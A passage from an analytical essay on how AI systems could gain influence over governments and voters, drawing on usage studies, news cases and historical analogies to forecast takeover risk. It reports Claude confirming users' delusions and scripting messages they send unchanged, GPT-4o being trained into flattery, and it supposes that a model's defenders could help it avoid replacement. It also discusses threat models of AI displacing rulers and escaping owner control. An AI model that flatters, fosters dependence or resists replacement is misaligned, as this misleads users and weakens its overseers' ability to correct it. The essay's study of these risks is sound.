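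Some of the omissions make AI look more dangerous than it is. Outside an experiment, people who aren't paid to listen to a chatbot could ignore it, and they would hear from friends, newspapers and the other side. To bring a dictator to power, an AI would also have to win over soldiers and allies, who risk far more than survey participants do.

### Whether small effects add up or cancel out

So many people use AI that even a tiny average effect could change many decisions. If 50 million voters used the same assistant and a hidden instruction made one in 200 of them switch their vote, 250,000 votes would change. The company could reach all of these voters at once without hiring canvassers. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

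The opposing view is that rival messages cancel out. If both parties have equally good chatbots and reach the same voters, each may undo most of what the other achieves, as probably already happens with much political advertising. Voters also forget the messages they hear, and many avoid politics. Only about 0.7% of conversations in the eight-week study concerned the 2026 midterm elections, even though the campaign was under way. It is also hard to hide an instruction that changes what a chatbot tells millions of users, because outsiders can ask it the same questions every week and notice when its answers change.

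None of these experiments exposed the same person to two competing chatbots, so nobody knows how completely their effects would cancel out. Both sides would also need access to a good system. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company supplying both sides could still favor one by deciding which positions its models will argue for. Small charities might benefit from cheap persuasion, but a rich campaign can pay to reach more people with the same model.

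Rival messages can cancel each other out, and voters may pay little attention to them. These are good reasons to doubt that chatbots alone will produce large swings in national elections, but they apply much less to an office that gets its advice from one system. The South Korean savers saw a single recommendation, with no rival adviser to dispute it, and more than a third of the difference between the two versions carried over into their portfolios.

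## What deployed AI systems show so far

Researchers recruited and paid the savers and voters in those experiments. Records of ordinary use show what people ask an AI for their own reasons, but seldom what those people would have done without it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so they could use records that outsiders can't see.

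### What people let Claude decide

The researchers looked for three kinds of distortion. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. Claude could lead this person to believe that the forest is only scrubland (reality distortion). It could press them to put jobs above wildlife when that isn't what they really value (value judgement distortion). Or it could write them a public comment on the project that doesn't express their view (action distortion).

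A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion and rated it none, mild, moderate or severe. They rated a case severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot, or a user left decisions in many parts of their life to Claude.

| Distortion | Most common pattern | Share of conversations with severe potential |
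|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude emphatically agrees with what the user already suspects | 0.076% |
| Value judgement | Claude passes judgement on the character of somebody in the user's life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Action | Claude writes a complete message or script, and the user appears to use it unchanged | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |

At the rate found for severe reality distortion, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases a day. The risk depends heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software, which made up about 40% of all use.

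Claude seldom invented falsehoods in these conversations. More often, users arrived with a suspicion, such as that relatives or the police were watching them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". The users then built on the answer and asked again. Others asked Claude what to write to a partner, and it gave them the exact wording, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending it. They rarely objected to its answers.

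Some conversations also contained signs of actual harm. In about one in 2,100 conversations, the user had apparently adopted a false belief, and some of these users ended relationships or lost money. In about one in 5,600, the user had acted on Claude's advice in a way that didn't fit their values, often by sending a message they regretted. The true numbers may well be higher, because people who regret a message have little reason to tell the chatbot.

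These rates are rough, though. Claude itself rated the conversations, and in a test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That standard is lenient on a four-level scale, because it counts a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a "severe" one. Severe cases are also so rare that even a few false alarms per thousand conversations would distort the count.

### Higher ratings and a rise during 2025

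Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Users who showed signs of having acted against their own values gave lower ratings than average, but those who seemed to have adopted a false belief gave higher ratings than average, probably because they didn't know it was false.

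This partly supports Oberman's model, in which an adviser learns to encourage dependence because deferential users approve of it more. But an AI would learn to do this only if its training rewarded it. To test this, Sharma and colleagues had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts and used a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, to pick the best. The chosen replies encouraged disempowerment about as often as the others. Ordinary training therefore did little to cause or correct the problem in this test.

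Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations for long, so the researchers tracked changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10%.

Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping at once, which suggests the new models weren't the whole cause. People also discussed risky topics more often, but the rate rose within those topics too, so the shift in topics doesn't explain the whole increase. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models made fewer obvious mistakes, people may have sent fewer complaints about mistakes, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the rated ones. The data can't separate these explanations,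 because users weren't randomly assigned to models and people who rate conversations aren't typical users.

Sharma and colleagues also deliberately left out most loss of skill. They don't count people as disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. By that standard, the driver in Oberman's example has lost nothing that matters, and perhaps a finance ministry whose forecasters have retired hasn't either, as long as the forecasts are good. The study measures what can go wrong within one conversation, so it doesn't measure dependence like the ministry's, which built up over thousands of unremarkable ones.

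### Officials and legislators

There is much less evidence on how politicians use AI, and most of it is anecdotal. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters. Its sponsor, Ramiro Rosário, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. He said the draft had included ideas he hadn't asked for, such as a deadline for replacing the meters. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, was criticized in 2025 after saying that he often asked AI for a second opinion. Sharma and colleagues cite a statistical analysis suggesting that some members of the British House of Commons use AI to write their speeches.

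These are cases of absorption, since the politicians could ignore the AI and had other people to ask. But Rosário's colleagues voted without knowing that an AI had written the draft. This did little harm because the draft was about water meters. It would matter more if many legislators privately took their drafts from the same model, because a debate between them would then contain fewer independent opinions than it appeared to.

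An official title can make an AI look more powerful than it is. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella a minister and said it would keep corruption out of public contracts. But the decree made Rama responsible for the system, and he could dismiss it more easily than a human minister, who might have supporters in parliament.

### Voters who ask chatbots

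*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults by the research centre AP-NORC before the 2026 midterm elections. In it, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites another survey in which two in five Americans said they had looked up election information with AI. The surveys asked different questions, which may explain much of the gap.

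The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of how seven AI services answered questions that people commonly type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and that 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. In Spanish, 32% of the voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

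If 12% of adults each asked one such question, and 5.9% of the answers could mislead them, about seven adults in every thousand would receive a misleading answer. Many would notice the mistake or check elsewhere. The rest could lose their vote, so an AI's mistakes can affect an election even if nobody intended them to.

Errors can also spread from one AI to another, as Schaul and Duncan describe. The Washington Post asked six chatbots for more than 3,000 voter guides, and ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist. The chatbots often relied on websites with false information that was apparently AI-generated. A campaign could exploit the same weakness on purpose by publishing pages for chatbots to find.

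The answers also depend on what voters have already heard. Gardner reports that when researchers asked questions based on popular attacks on a candidate, the share of citations that went to reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4%. Local news and partisan outlets gained some of that share. A rumour can therefore change which sources a chatbot uses by changing what voters ask, even if the chatbot has no political preference.

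### School bans and state laws

Labow reports that 64% of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, and that about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. Some of this unease has turned into resistance, most visibly in schools.

In September 2026, New York City banned AI tools for pupils up to the eighth grade, while allowing some approved tools in high schools. On the same day, Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for about 378,000 students. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the campaign behind these decisions. In March, New York had proposed leaving most decisions about pupils' use of AI to individual teachers. Parents and teachers protested, and the schools chancellor admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". This gives some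 support to Jedlička's expectation that people will notice what AI is doing to them and organise against it.

Both cities had blocked ChatGPT around the start of 2023. New York's chancellor announced a change of course within five months, and Los Angeles was considering looser rules by that summer. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if the cities try to reverse the new bans. But the restrictions have large gaps. New York puts few limits on staff, and the Los Angeles moratorium covers only the district's own devices, so students can still use AI on their phones. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) explains that switching off generative AI across a district may be impossible because companies keep adding it to other software. A school may have to give up a useful program to get rid of the AI inside it.

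State laws vary in how much they restrict AI. In 2025 Illinois prohibited companies from offering AI therapy, which is resistance in one narrow field. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York has passed a similar law. These two laws are closer to absorption than to a ban, because they let companies build and sell powerful models while giving the state information it would need if it later wanted to stop them.

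### Covert campaigns by governments

A government can use AI to gain an advantage over its rivals while its own officials stay in charge. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes two attempts. Russian operators set up a research centre in Latin America that claimed to study the region's Indian diaspora. They used ChatGPT to help run it and to forge leaked documents, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the false claims spread so widely that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also posted batches of AI-written comments on social media, which few people liked or answered.

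The Russian centre hired local researchers who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. They were human proxies for Russia rather than for an AI, because Russia chose the targets and gave the orders. ChatGPT did work that a forger, a translator or an editor could have done. OpenAI concluded that the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The forged documents and planted articles got further than the mass-produced comments, so the campaigns did best where people had worked to look trustworthy.

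Covert influence campaigns sometimes target AI policy itself. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of Chinese origin that secretly joined the opponents' side in the American debate over new data centres. Many Americans oppose data centres for their own reasons, so a government trying to gauge resistance to AI has to separate genuine protest from protest that a rival is encouraging, without blaming the rival for all of it.

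OpenAI's reports show that these campaigns existed and roughly how far their material spread, but nobody has measured how many people changed their minds because of it. The reports also cover only the accounts OpenAI caught. A more careful group could run a downloaded model on its own computers, where no AI company would see what it was doing.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest contest between a state and an AI developer began over a $200 million contract that Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. After the talks failed, the government designated Anthropic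 a supply chain risk in February 2026.

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which disagreed. In August a judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had retaliated unlawfully and called one designation "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from other companies' defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

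Anthropic and the Pentagon each feared a danger that Forethought also describes. Anthropic worried about what a government might do with AI that carried out every order. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon had reason to fear that the company "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not do work the Pentagon considered authorised. They disagreed about which people should have the final say over what Claude does, and neither fear requires Claude to have any ambition.

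So far, the Pentagon has shown that it can drop a leading AI supplier, Anthropic. Anthropic went to court in response, whereas the East India Company went to war when Mir Qasim ended its tax advantages in Bengal. Even a complete victory in court wouldn't have forced the Pentagon to renew the contract, and the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers with models of similar quality.

The dispute is less reassuring about whether companies can limit what the government does with AI. A company that refuses to allow some uses of its AI can act as a check, a little like an officer who refuses an illegal order. That check is much weaker if the government can punish the company and buy from a more willing rival. Having other suppliers keeps the state from depending on one company, but it also makes any one company's objections easier to avoid.

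### AI systems with money and defenders

A few AI systems have attracted money or supporters of their own. The best-known case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the artist Andy Ayrey connected to an account on X. In 2024 it posted that it wanted money, and the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin. That October an unknown person created a cryptocurrency based on one of the chatbot's jokes. Truth Terminal promoted it, speculators bought it, and its total value briefly passed $1 billion. People also sent some of the coins to a wallet associated with the chatbot, which brought the wallet's value on paper to more than $1 million.

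Truth Terminal wrote strange and funny posts that people wanted to share, and without those posts there would have been no coin. People did nearly everything else: Ayrey built the system and screened its posts, somebody else created the coin, and traders bought it hoping to sell at a profit. People also had to control the wallet, because software can't legally own property. The case shows that a chatbot can attract money very quickly when its supporters expect to get rich. It's weak evidence that an AI could keep the money or spend it on a plan its owner disliked.

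GPT-4o had far more defenders. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested online, some saying they had lost a friend, and OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI withdrew the model again in February 2026, despite more protests, and said that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

There is no good evidence that GPT-4o organised any of this, but its training may have helped create its defenders. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made the model flatter its users, and attributed the problem partly to training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A company that trains an AI to please people may end up with customers who fight to keep it, even if neither the company nor the AI planned this. Such customers would be useful to an AI that wanted to avoid being replaced.

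Sharma and colleagues found a more intense form of this attachment among some Claude users. These users treated the AI as a partner, recorded anniversaries, and kept files to preserve its identity between conversations. Some came to believe that the AI was conscious and that its maker was abusing it. So far, such people have been too few and too loosely organised to stop a company from retiring a model, though they did delay OpenAI from retiring one by about six months.

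### Displacement, and what observers could miss

None of these AI systems has displaced the people who held authority before it was deployed, or the companies that own the models. Rama could dismiss his AI minister, the Pentagon is removing Claude, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

A case that was only halfway there would be harder to recognise. An observer who visited the finance ministry in its third year would have described it as a success for absorption. The ministry's dependence on the system would have shown only if someone had tried to work without it, and institutions rarely try that while a system is working well.

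Outsiders also can't easily find out what an AI tells other people. Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, reports that one group of researchers studying chatbots' answers about elections thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias. If answers vary from one user to another, researchers who ask the same question every week may miss a slant that affects only some voters. An official who consults an AI on a private phone leaves no public record.

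The Pentagon's removal of Claude could provide some of the missing evidence, such as which work slowed down, how long it took to replace Claude, and whether staff could still do any of the tasks themselves. A military has good reasons to keep such details secret, so a civilian agency that changed suppliers and published the results would be more helpful.

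## How far past cases can forecast AI influence

No AI system has yet displaced a government, so forecasters can't estimate the danger by counting past AI takeovers. They have to use cases involving soldiers, printing presses or electric motors instead. A single case can refute the claim that something is impossible, and Kokotajlo uses the conquistadors for little more than that. Estimating a probability from such cases is much harder.

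### What three famous conquests add

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that small forces commonly overthrow powerful states, and an 80% chance that they rarely do. The reader then learns about Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque. How much this should change the estimate depends on how much more likely the reader was to come across three such conquests if they are common than if they are rare.

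If such feats were common, the reader would almost certainly find three, say with probability 0.95. But the reader would probably find three even if they were rare, because many people have tried over the centuries and historians write mostly about the winners. Call that probability 0.90. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

P(common | three conquests) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.90) = 0.19 / 0.91 ≈ 0.21

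Three extraordinary conquests have raised the estimate only from 20% to 21%. These numbers are illustrative, but 0.90 is plausible, because if 265 expeditions each had a 2% chance of success, at least three would succeed about 90% of the time. Replacing 0.95 with 1 would raise the estimate only to 22%.

To judge how likely success is, the reader needs to know how many people tried. Suppose a historian lists every attempt that meets a rule fixed in advance, such as a force of under 2,000 arriving by sea to seize a state or a major port. Suppose also that success is either common, with a 20% chance per attempt, or rare, with a 2% chance, and that we start with a 20% probability that it is common. If the list has 20 attempts and three successes, that probability rises to about 89%. If it has 200 attempts and three successes, the probability falls almost to zero.

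Such a list would be hard to compile because failed expeditions leave fewer records. The Spanish crown licensed many expeditions in writing, so a historian could start from those licences, which exist whether or not the expedition came back. Cortés would be missing because he sailed without permission. The list would also separate the expeditions that lost to a powerful state from those that starved.

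### Linked cases and disputed causes

Even a complete list would contain less evidence than its length suggests, because the cases influenced one another. Pizarro learned from Cortés, and both led Spaniards with similar weapons against empires that had never seen a horse. Statisticians sometimes estimate the number of independent cases that n linked ones are worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their outcomes. With three cases and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is 1.5. Large datasets have the same weakness. Comin and Hobijn's 15 technologies in 166 countries make nearly 2,500 pairs, but a country without electricity won't have many computers, and a civil war can delay every technology at once.

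A forecaster also needs to know why a past event happened. If horses and smallpox explain the fall of Tenochtitlan, an AI might need an overwhelming advantage to do anything similar, and governments should watch for sudden inventions. If the city fell because the Mexica's neighbours hated them, a modest advantage in a divided society might be enough, and governments should worry more about a faction that arms itself with AI. Historians still disagree after five centuries, and Zabel found it hard even in hindsight to say what Moctezuma should have done. Reading more about Mexico may never settle this, since all the possible causes were present there. Studying conquests in which one of them was missing would help more.

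A theory can also leave out a cause altogether. Jedlička accuses the scenarios of gradual disempowerment of doing this with public resistance.

### Choosing which cases to count

A *reference class* is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a frequency. The eight encounters between rulers and the people who served or challenged them, from the Jesuits in Beijing to the Māori, show how much a forecast depends on which cases the forecaster includes.

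| Reference class | Cases that ended in displacement |
|---|---|
| All eight encounters | 4 of 8 |
| Advisers with no troops of their own | 0 of 3 |
| Servants or companies that commanded troops | 3 of 4 |

A forecaster could defend putting the chance that a powerful newcomer displaces a ruler at zero, 50% or 75%, depending on which class of past cases they use. An AI could belong with either the advisers or the armed servants, depending on its job. A forecaster who counted major technologies instead, such as the telephone and the steamship, would find few that displaced a ruler. Narrower classes contain cases that resemble AI more closely, but fewer of them, and no formula gives the right compromise.

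With a good reference class, the method can work very well. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) retells how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped design a course on decision-making for Israeli schools. His colleagues expected their proposal to take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced of them to think of similar projects. He recalled that about 40% of those teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. But its members had dozens of similar committees to learn from, and nobody doubted that their own was comparable.

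### Nuclear weapons, factories or computers

Hatz notes that people have compared AI to fire, the human brain, and an encounter with aliens. Nuclear comparisons dominate proposals about global catastrophes and international security. This popularity is only weak evidence that the comparison is good, because people who already fear a catastrophe will naturally think of a technology that could cause one.

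*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) presents three comparisons. The table lists the main expectations and policies Makrehchi associates with each, along with one important difference from AI.

| AI compared with | What to expect | What to do | An important difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A small chance of irreversible disaster | Independent audits, incident reports, export controls | Bombs need rare materials, while copying a released model is cheap |
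| The Industrial Revolution | Growth in the long run, after painful disruption | Retraining, wage insurance, competition policy | Factory machines mostly replaced physical work |
| Computing since the 1970s | Nearly everyone uses it, and a few firms control production | Safeguards for privacy and accountability | Earlier computers didn't make plans of their own |

These comparisons can lead to opposite policies. For example, two people who agree on every fact about a company's most capable model could still disagree about whether a government should let the company publish it for anyone to download. The one who thinks of nuclear weapons will say no, because nobody can recall a design once it has spread, while the one who thinks of personal computers may say yes, because free software has been a lasting counterweight to dominant firms.

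Forecasts based on different past cases would also differ on who ends up in charge. Nuclear weapons gave a handful of governments more power over everyone else. Factories first enriched their owners, and workers won a share of power through decades of strikes and new laws. Personal computers and the internet made a few companies enormous but mostly left the governments above them in place.

Makrehchi accepts all three comparisons at once, treating most uses of AI as manageable and a few as potentially catastrophic. This is a sensible precaution, but a forecast that allows for both ordinary progress and catastrophe is hard to prove wrong. The paper's five tests are more useful. These are whether simple trends still predict AI's performance, whether AI improves itself without human oversight, whether audits and incident reports reduce harm, whether computing power and energy still limit progress,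 and whether schools, courts and labour markets adapt within years. If institutions were instead overwhelmed within months, that would suggest a break with the past.

The evidence on self-improvement is already mixed, since Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research but people still supervise the work. The tests have no numerical thresholds, so two observers could draw different conclusions from this. But the tests at least focus attention on what AI is doing rather than what it resembles.

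Makrehchi also argues that history contains no true *singularity*, a break after which familiar laws and institutions stop working, because societies absorbed every earlier shock. The examples include the printing press, the Black Death and the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. Spain absorbed the Columbian Exchange, but the Mexica state did not survive it. Whether institutions coped with a shock therefore depends on whose institutions one counts, and with AI, people want to know whose institutions would cope. Humanity's survival of every shock so far is also less reassuring than it seems, because nobody would have been left to write the history of a disaster that killed everyone.

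### What no past case shares with AI

No ruler has ever faced a group of servants that could grow as quickly as a group of AI copies, or whose members were as alike. Al-Salih spent years buying and training his mamluks, and after the coup their leaders murdered one another. A company with enough computers can start another thousand copies of a model in minutes, all with the same training and the same flaws.

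AI could also speed events up. Parliament took a century after the Battle of Plassey to end the East India Company's rule. If AI shortened the rise of such a company from years to months, the political response might not speed up as much, even if legislators used AI too, because they would still have to meet, argue and win votes.

Displacement by an AI is also less likely than in the past cases because the people it might displace build it, house it and pay for its electricity. They can inspect it for disloyalty while it isn't running, store a replacement, train it from scratch and cut its power. Neither Turanshah nor any other sultan had comparable control over his soldiers. The owners' control protects them only if they notice a problem in time and are willing to act.

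An AI's speed and the ease of copying it raise a forecast of its influence, and its owner's physical control lowers it, but no past case shows by how much. Suppose a forecaster uses history to estimate a 2% chance of displacement. One colleague thinks the differences between AI and the past cases multiply the odds by ten, which gives about 17%, while another thinks they divide the odds by ten, which gives 0.2%. Years of archival work might change the original estimate from 2% to 3%, but the two colleagues would still disagree almost as much.

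### An experiment with analogies

Analogies are popular in politics. Green and Armstrong mention a study which found that analogies made up a third of the testimony at a Senate hearing on America's first development aid programme. People often stop looking once they find one that fits. When American officials approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, they relied on the example of Milford Haven in Wales, although that port had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

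Green and Armstrong tested whether a more careful method works better by asking experts to predict how eight real conflicts had ended. They disguised the conflicts, which included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover of a telephone company, and a quarrel over water in which one country threatened to bomb another's dam. For each conflict, the experts chose from three to six possible outcomes.

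Some experts simply gave their judgement. Others used *structured analogies*. They listed as many similar conflicts as they could, noted how each resembled and differed from the one being forecast, rated its similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its outcome to one of the options. The researchers then used the outcome of the most similar conflict as the forecast.

| Forecasts | Share correct |
|---|---|
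| Choosing at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all | 46% |
| Only one analogy | 38% |
| Two or more analogies | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Experts who relied on their own judgement forecast the outcomes of eight conflicts little better than chance. Forecasts based on structured analogies were more accurate in seven of the eight, and in the water dispute accuracy rose from 50% to 92%. They were less accurate in the nurses' dispute, and only 8% were correct for the takeover. Neither years of experience in conflict management nor discussing the problem with others improved accuracy.

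In 22 cases, experts predicted an outcome that contradicted the analogies they had just listed. A quarter of these predictions were right, whereas the mechanical rule would have been right 45% of the time.

The 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts, and the researchers did not assign experts to the methods at random. Experts who could think of several analogies may have known more about that kind of dispute, which would partly explain their accuracy. An expert forecasting a nurses' strike can also draw on many earlier disputes of the same kind, but nobody has direct experience of an AI that displaced a government. Experts with a single analogy did only slightly better than those who could think of none (38% against 34%), so a forecast based on Cortés alone may gain little from the comparison.

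### Korea, Munich and the war in Vietnam

The political scientist Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argues that leaders use historical analogies to make decisions as well as to defend them afterwards. Khong drew on interviews with senior officials and newly declassified documents, and concluded that three analogies account for the choices that took the United States into the Vietnam War.

One analogy was Munich, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938. American leaders had learned from it never to appease an aggressor. Another was Korea, where American troops had saved the non-communist south from the communist north, but China had joined the war when those troops advanced too far. President Johnson's gradual escalation in Vietnam fits both lessons of Korea, to defend the south and to avoid drawing China in. The third was Dien Bien Phu, the battle that ended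 French rule in Vietnam in 1954.

The French defeat was the only one of these cases that had happened in Vietnam, and it was a reason to stay out. George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned that the United States might repeat it. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, answered with a memo on how America's position in 1965 differed from France's. Bundy had good points, but the comparison with Korea needed the same scrutiny. In Korea a regular army had invaded across a border, while many of the fighters in South Vietnam were guerrillas who lived there.

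Other writers think Johnson acted at least as much out of fear that voters would blame him for losing South Vietnam. If so, better analogies might have changed little. But Johnson's advisers took the comparisons seriously enough to argue about them, and they looked hardest for faults in the comparison whose conclusion they disliked. Supporters and opponents of AI regulation can easily do the same when AI is compared to nuclear weapons or personal computers.

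### What experts expect

Where history gives no clear frequency, people often ask experts for their own estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then change their minds. Between September and November 2025, the 272 experts estimated the probability that each of 24 kinds of risk would cause a catastrophe within five years. The three most relevant to AI influence were:

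| Risk | If organisations add no new safeguards | With cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as manipulation or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power concentrated in the groups that own or control AI | 18% | 11% |
| AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend | about 17% | 9% |

These numbers are high, but they are estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, not specifically a takeover. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A financial crisis could easily cost $100 billion and leave every government in place. The rows also overlap, so a reader can't add them up. The experts did not all imagine the same safeguards, since the question described them only as "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

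Experts rated only the risks they knew about, which draws on relevant knowledge but may also favor people who study a danger because it worries them. They had no record of accurate forecasts, and in earlier research specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters did. They disagreed more about power concentration, dangerous capabilities and misaligned AI than about risks such as cybercrime, which the paper attributes to the lack of historical frequencies. Asking 272 people doesn't remove the uncertainty about reference classes if each of them has to choose one privately before giving a number.

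### Forecasting records

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, because many of them can already be compared with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

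Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd's forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was higher than most, but he expected models to score 32% by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

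Some forecasts were accurate, and others were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. The median for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, although forecasters underestimated progress on a computer-security benchmark by 20 percentage points. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had reached only about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the fast-moving scenario they had helped to write. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. Even that scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was around $65 billion.

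Todd's early forecasts were too low partly because it was unclear whether a speed-up that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a figure halfway between the new trend and the older, slower one. Superforecasters may have been even more inclined to expect a return to the older trend, since they usually start from how often similar things have happened before. This method makes people slow to notice when a process has changed.

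But people can forecast capability well and still be wrong about influence. A model that learns to prove theorems doesn't gain influence over the national budget by doing so. Todd points out that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. However, GDP and employment don't measure influence, because a finance ministry could become completely dependent on one AI system without any visible change in them.

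A forecaster can roughly separate predictions about AI capability from predictions about institutions by multiplying three probabilities: that AI becomes capable enough by some date, that institutions then come to depend on it, and that they can't reverse this. Suppose these are 40%, 30% and 10%, for a total of 1.2%. A year of surprising progress might raise the first to 90%, but the total would still be only 2.7%, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty would be about institutions. The other two probabilities may change as well, because faster progress leaves institutions less time to prepare, so a forecaster who raises the first should reconsider them.

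Forecasters could ask about influence directly, for example whether any national government will go a month without its main AI supplier before 2030 and still meet its legal deadlines. Such questions eventually have clear answers, which would give forecasters the track record on influence that they now lack.

### Using a case well

A historical case is much more useful when someone states the mechanism that is supposed to carry over to AI. For example, the East India Company may have been able to take over Bengal because a ruler can't dismiss a servant who commands an army and to whom the ruler owes money. That claim could be wrong, so researchers can test it. Arguing that AI companies could take over states because the East India Company took over Bengal only points to a resemblance.

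The best test of the mechanism is a case where it should have worked and didn't. The janissaries had helped depose several Ottoman sultans before Mahmud II moved against them in 1826. He first built up a loyal artillery corps, which then shelled their barracks, and he abolished the janissaries. Adding this case to the other cases of armed servants lowers the frequency of displacement from three in four to three in five. It also improves our account of the mechanism, because it suggests that armed servants are most dangerous to a ruler with no other force to call on.

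Anyone testing the improved version should write down a prediction before reading about the next case, as Kokotajlo did for the conquistadors. For example, the streltsy, Russia's old musketeer regiments, rebelled against Peter the Great in 1698. If the mechanism is right, the tsar could defeat them only if he had other reliable troops. It is better to choose cases by a fixed rule and have someone else score the predictions, since people tend to grade their own work generously.

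Differences between the case and AI matter most where they affect the mechanism. The supplier of the finance ministry's forecasting system has no army, so the lesson from Bengal doesn't apply to it directly. The minister depends on the supplier because she has no other way to produce a budget, and a small team of human forecasters would protect her much as the artillery protected Mahmud. If the government also bought robot soldiers, the lesson would apply in full. But Mahmud's gunners and the janissaries were different people, and the ruler would in effect have only one army if copies of the same model ran both the robot army and the reserve force meant to stop it.
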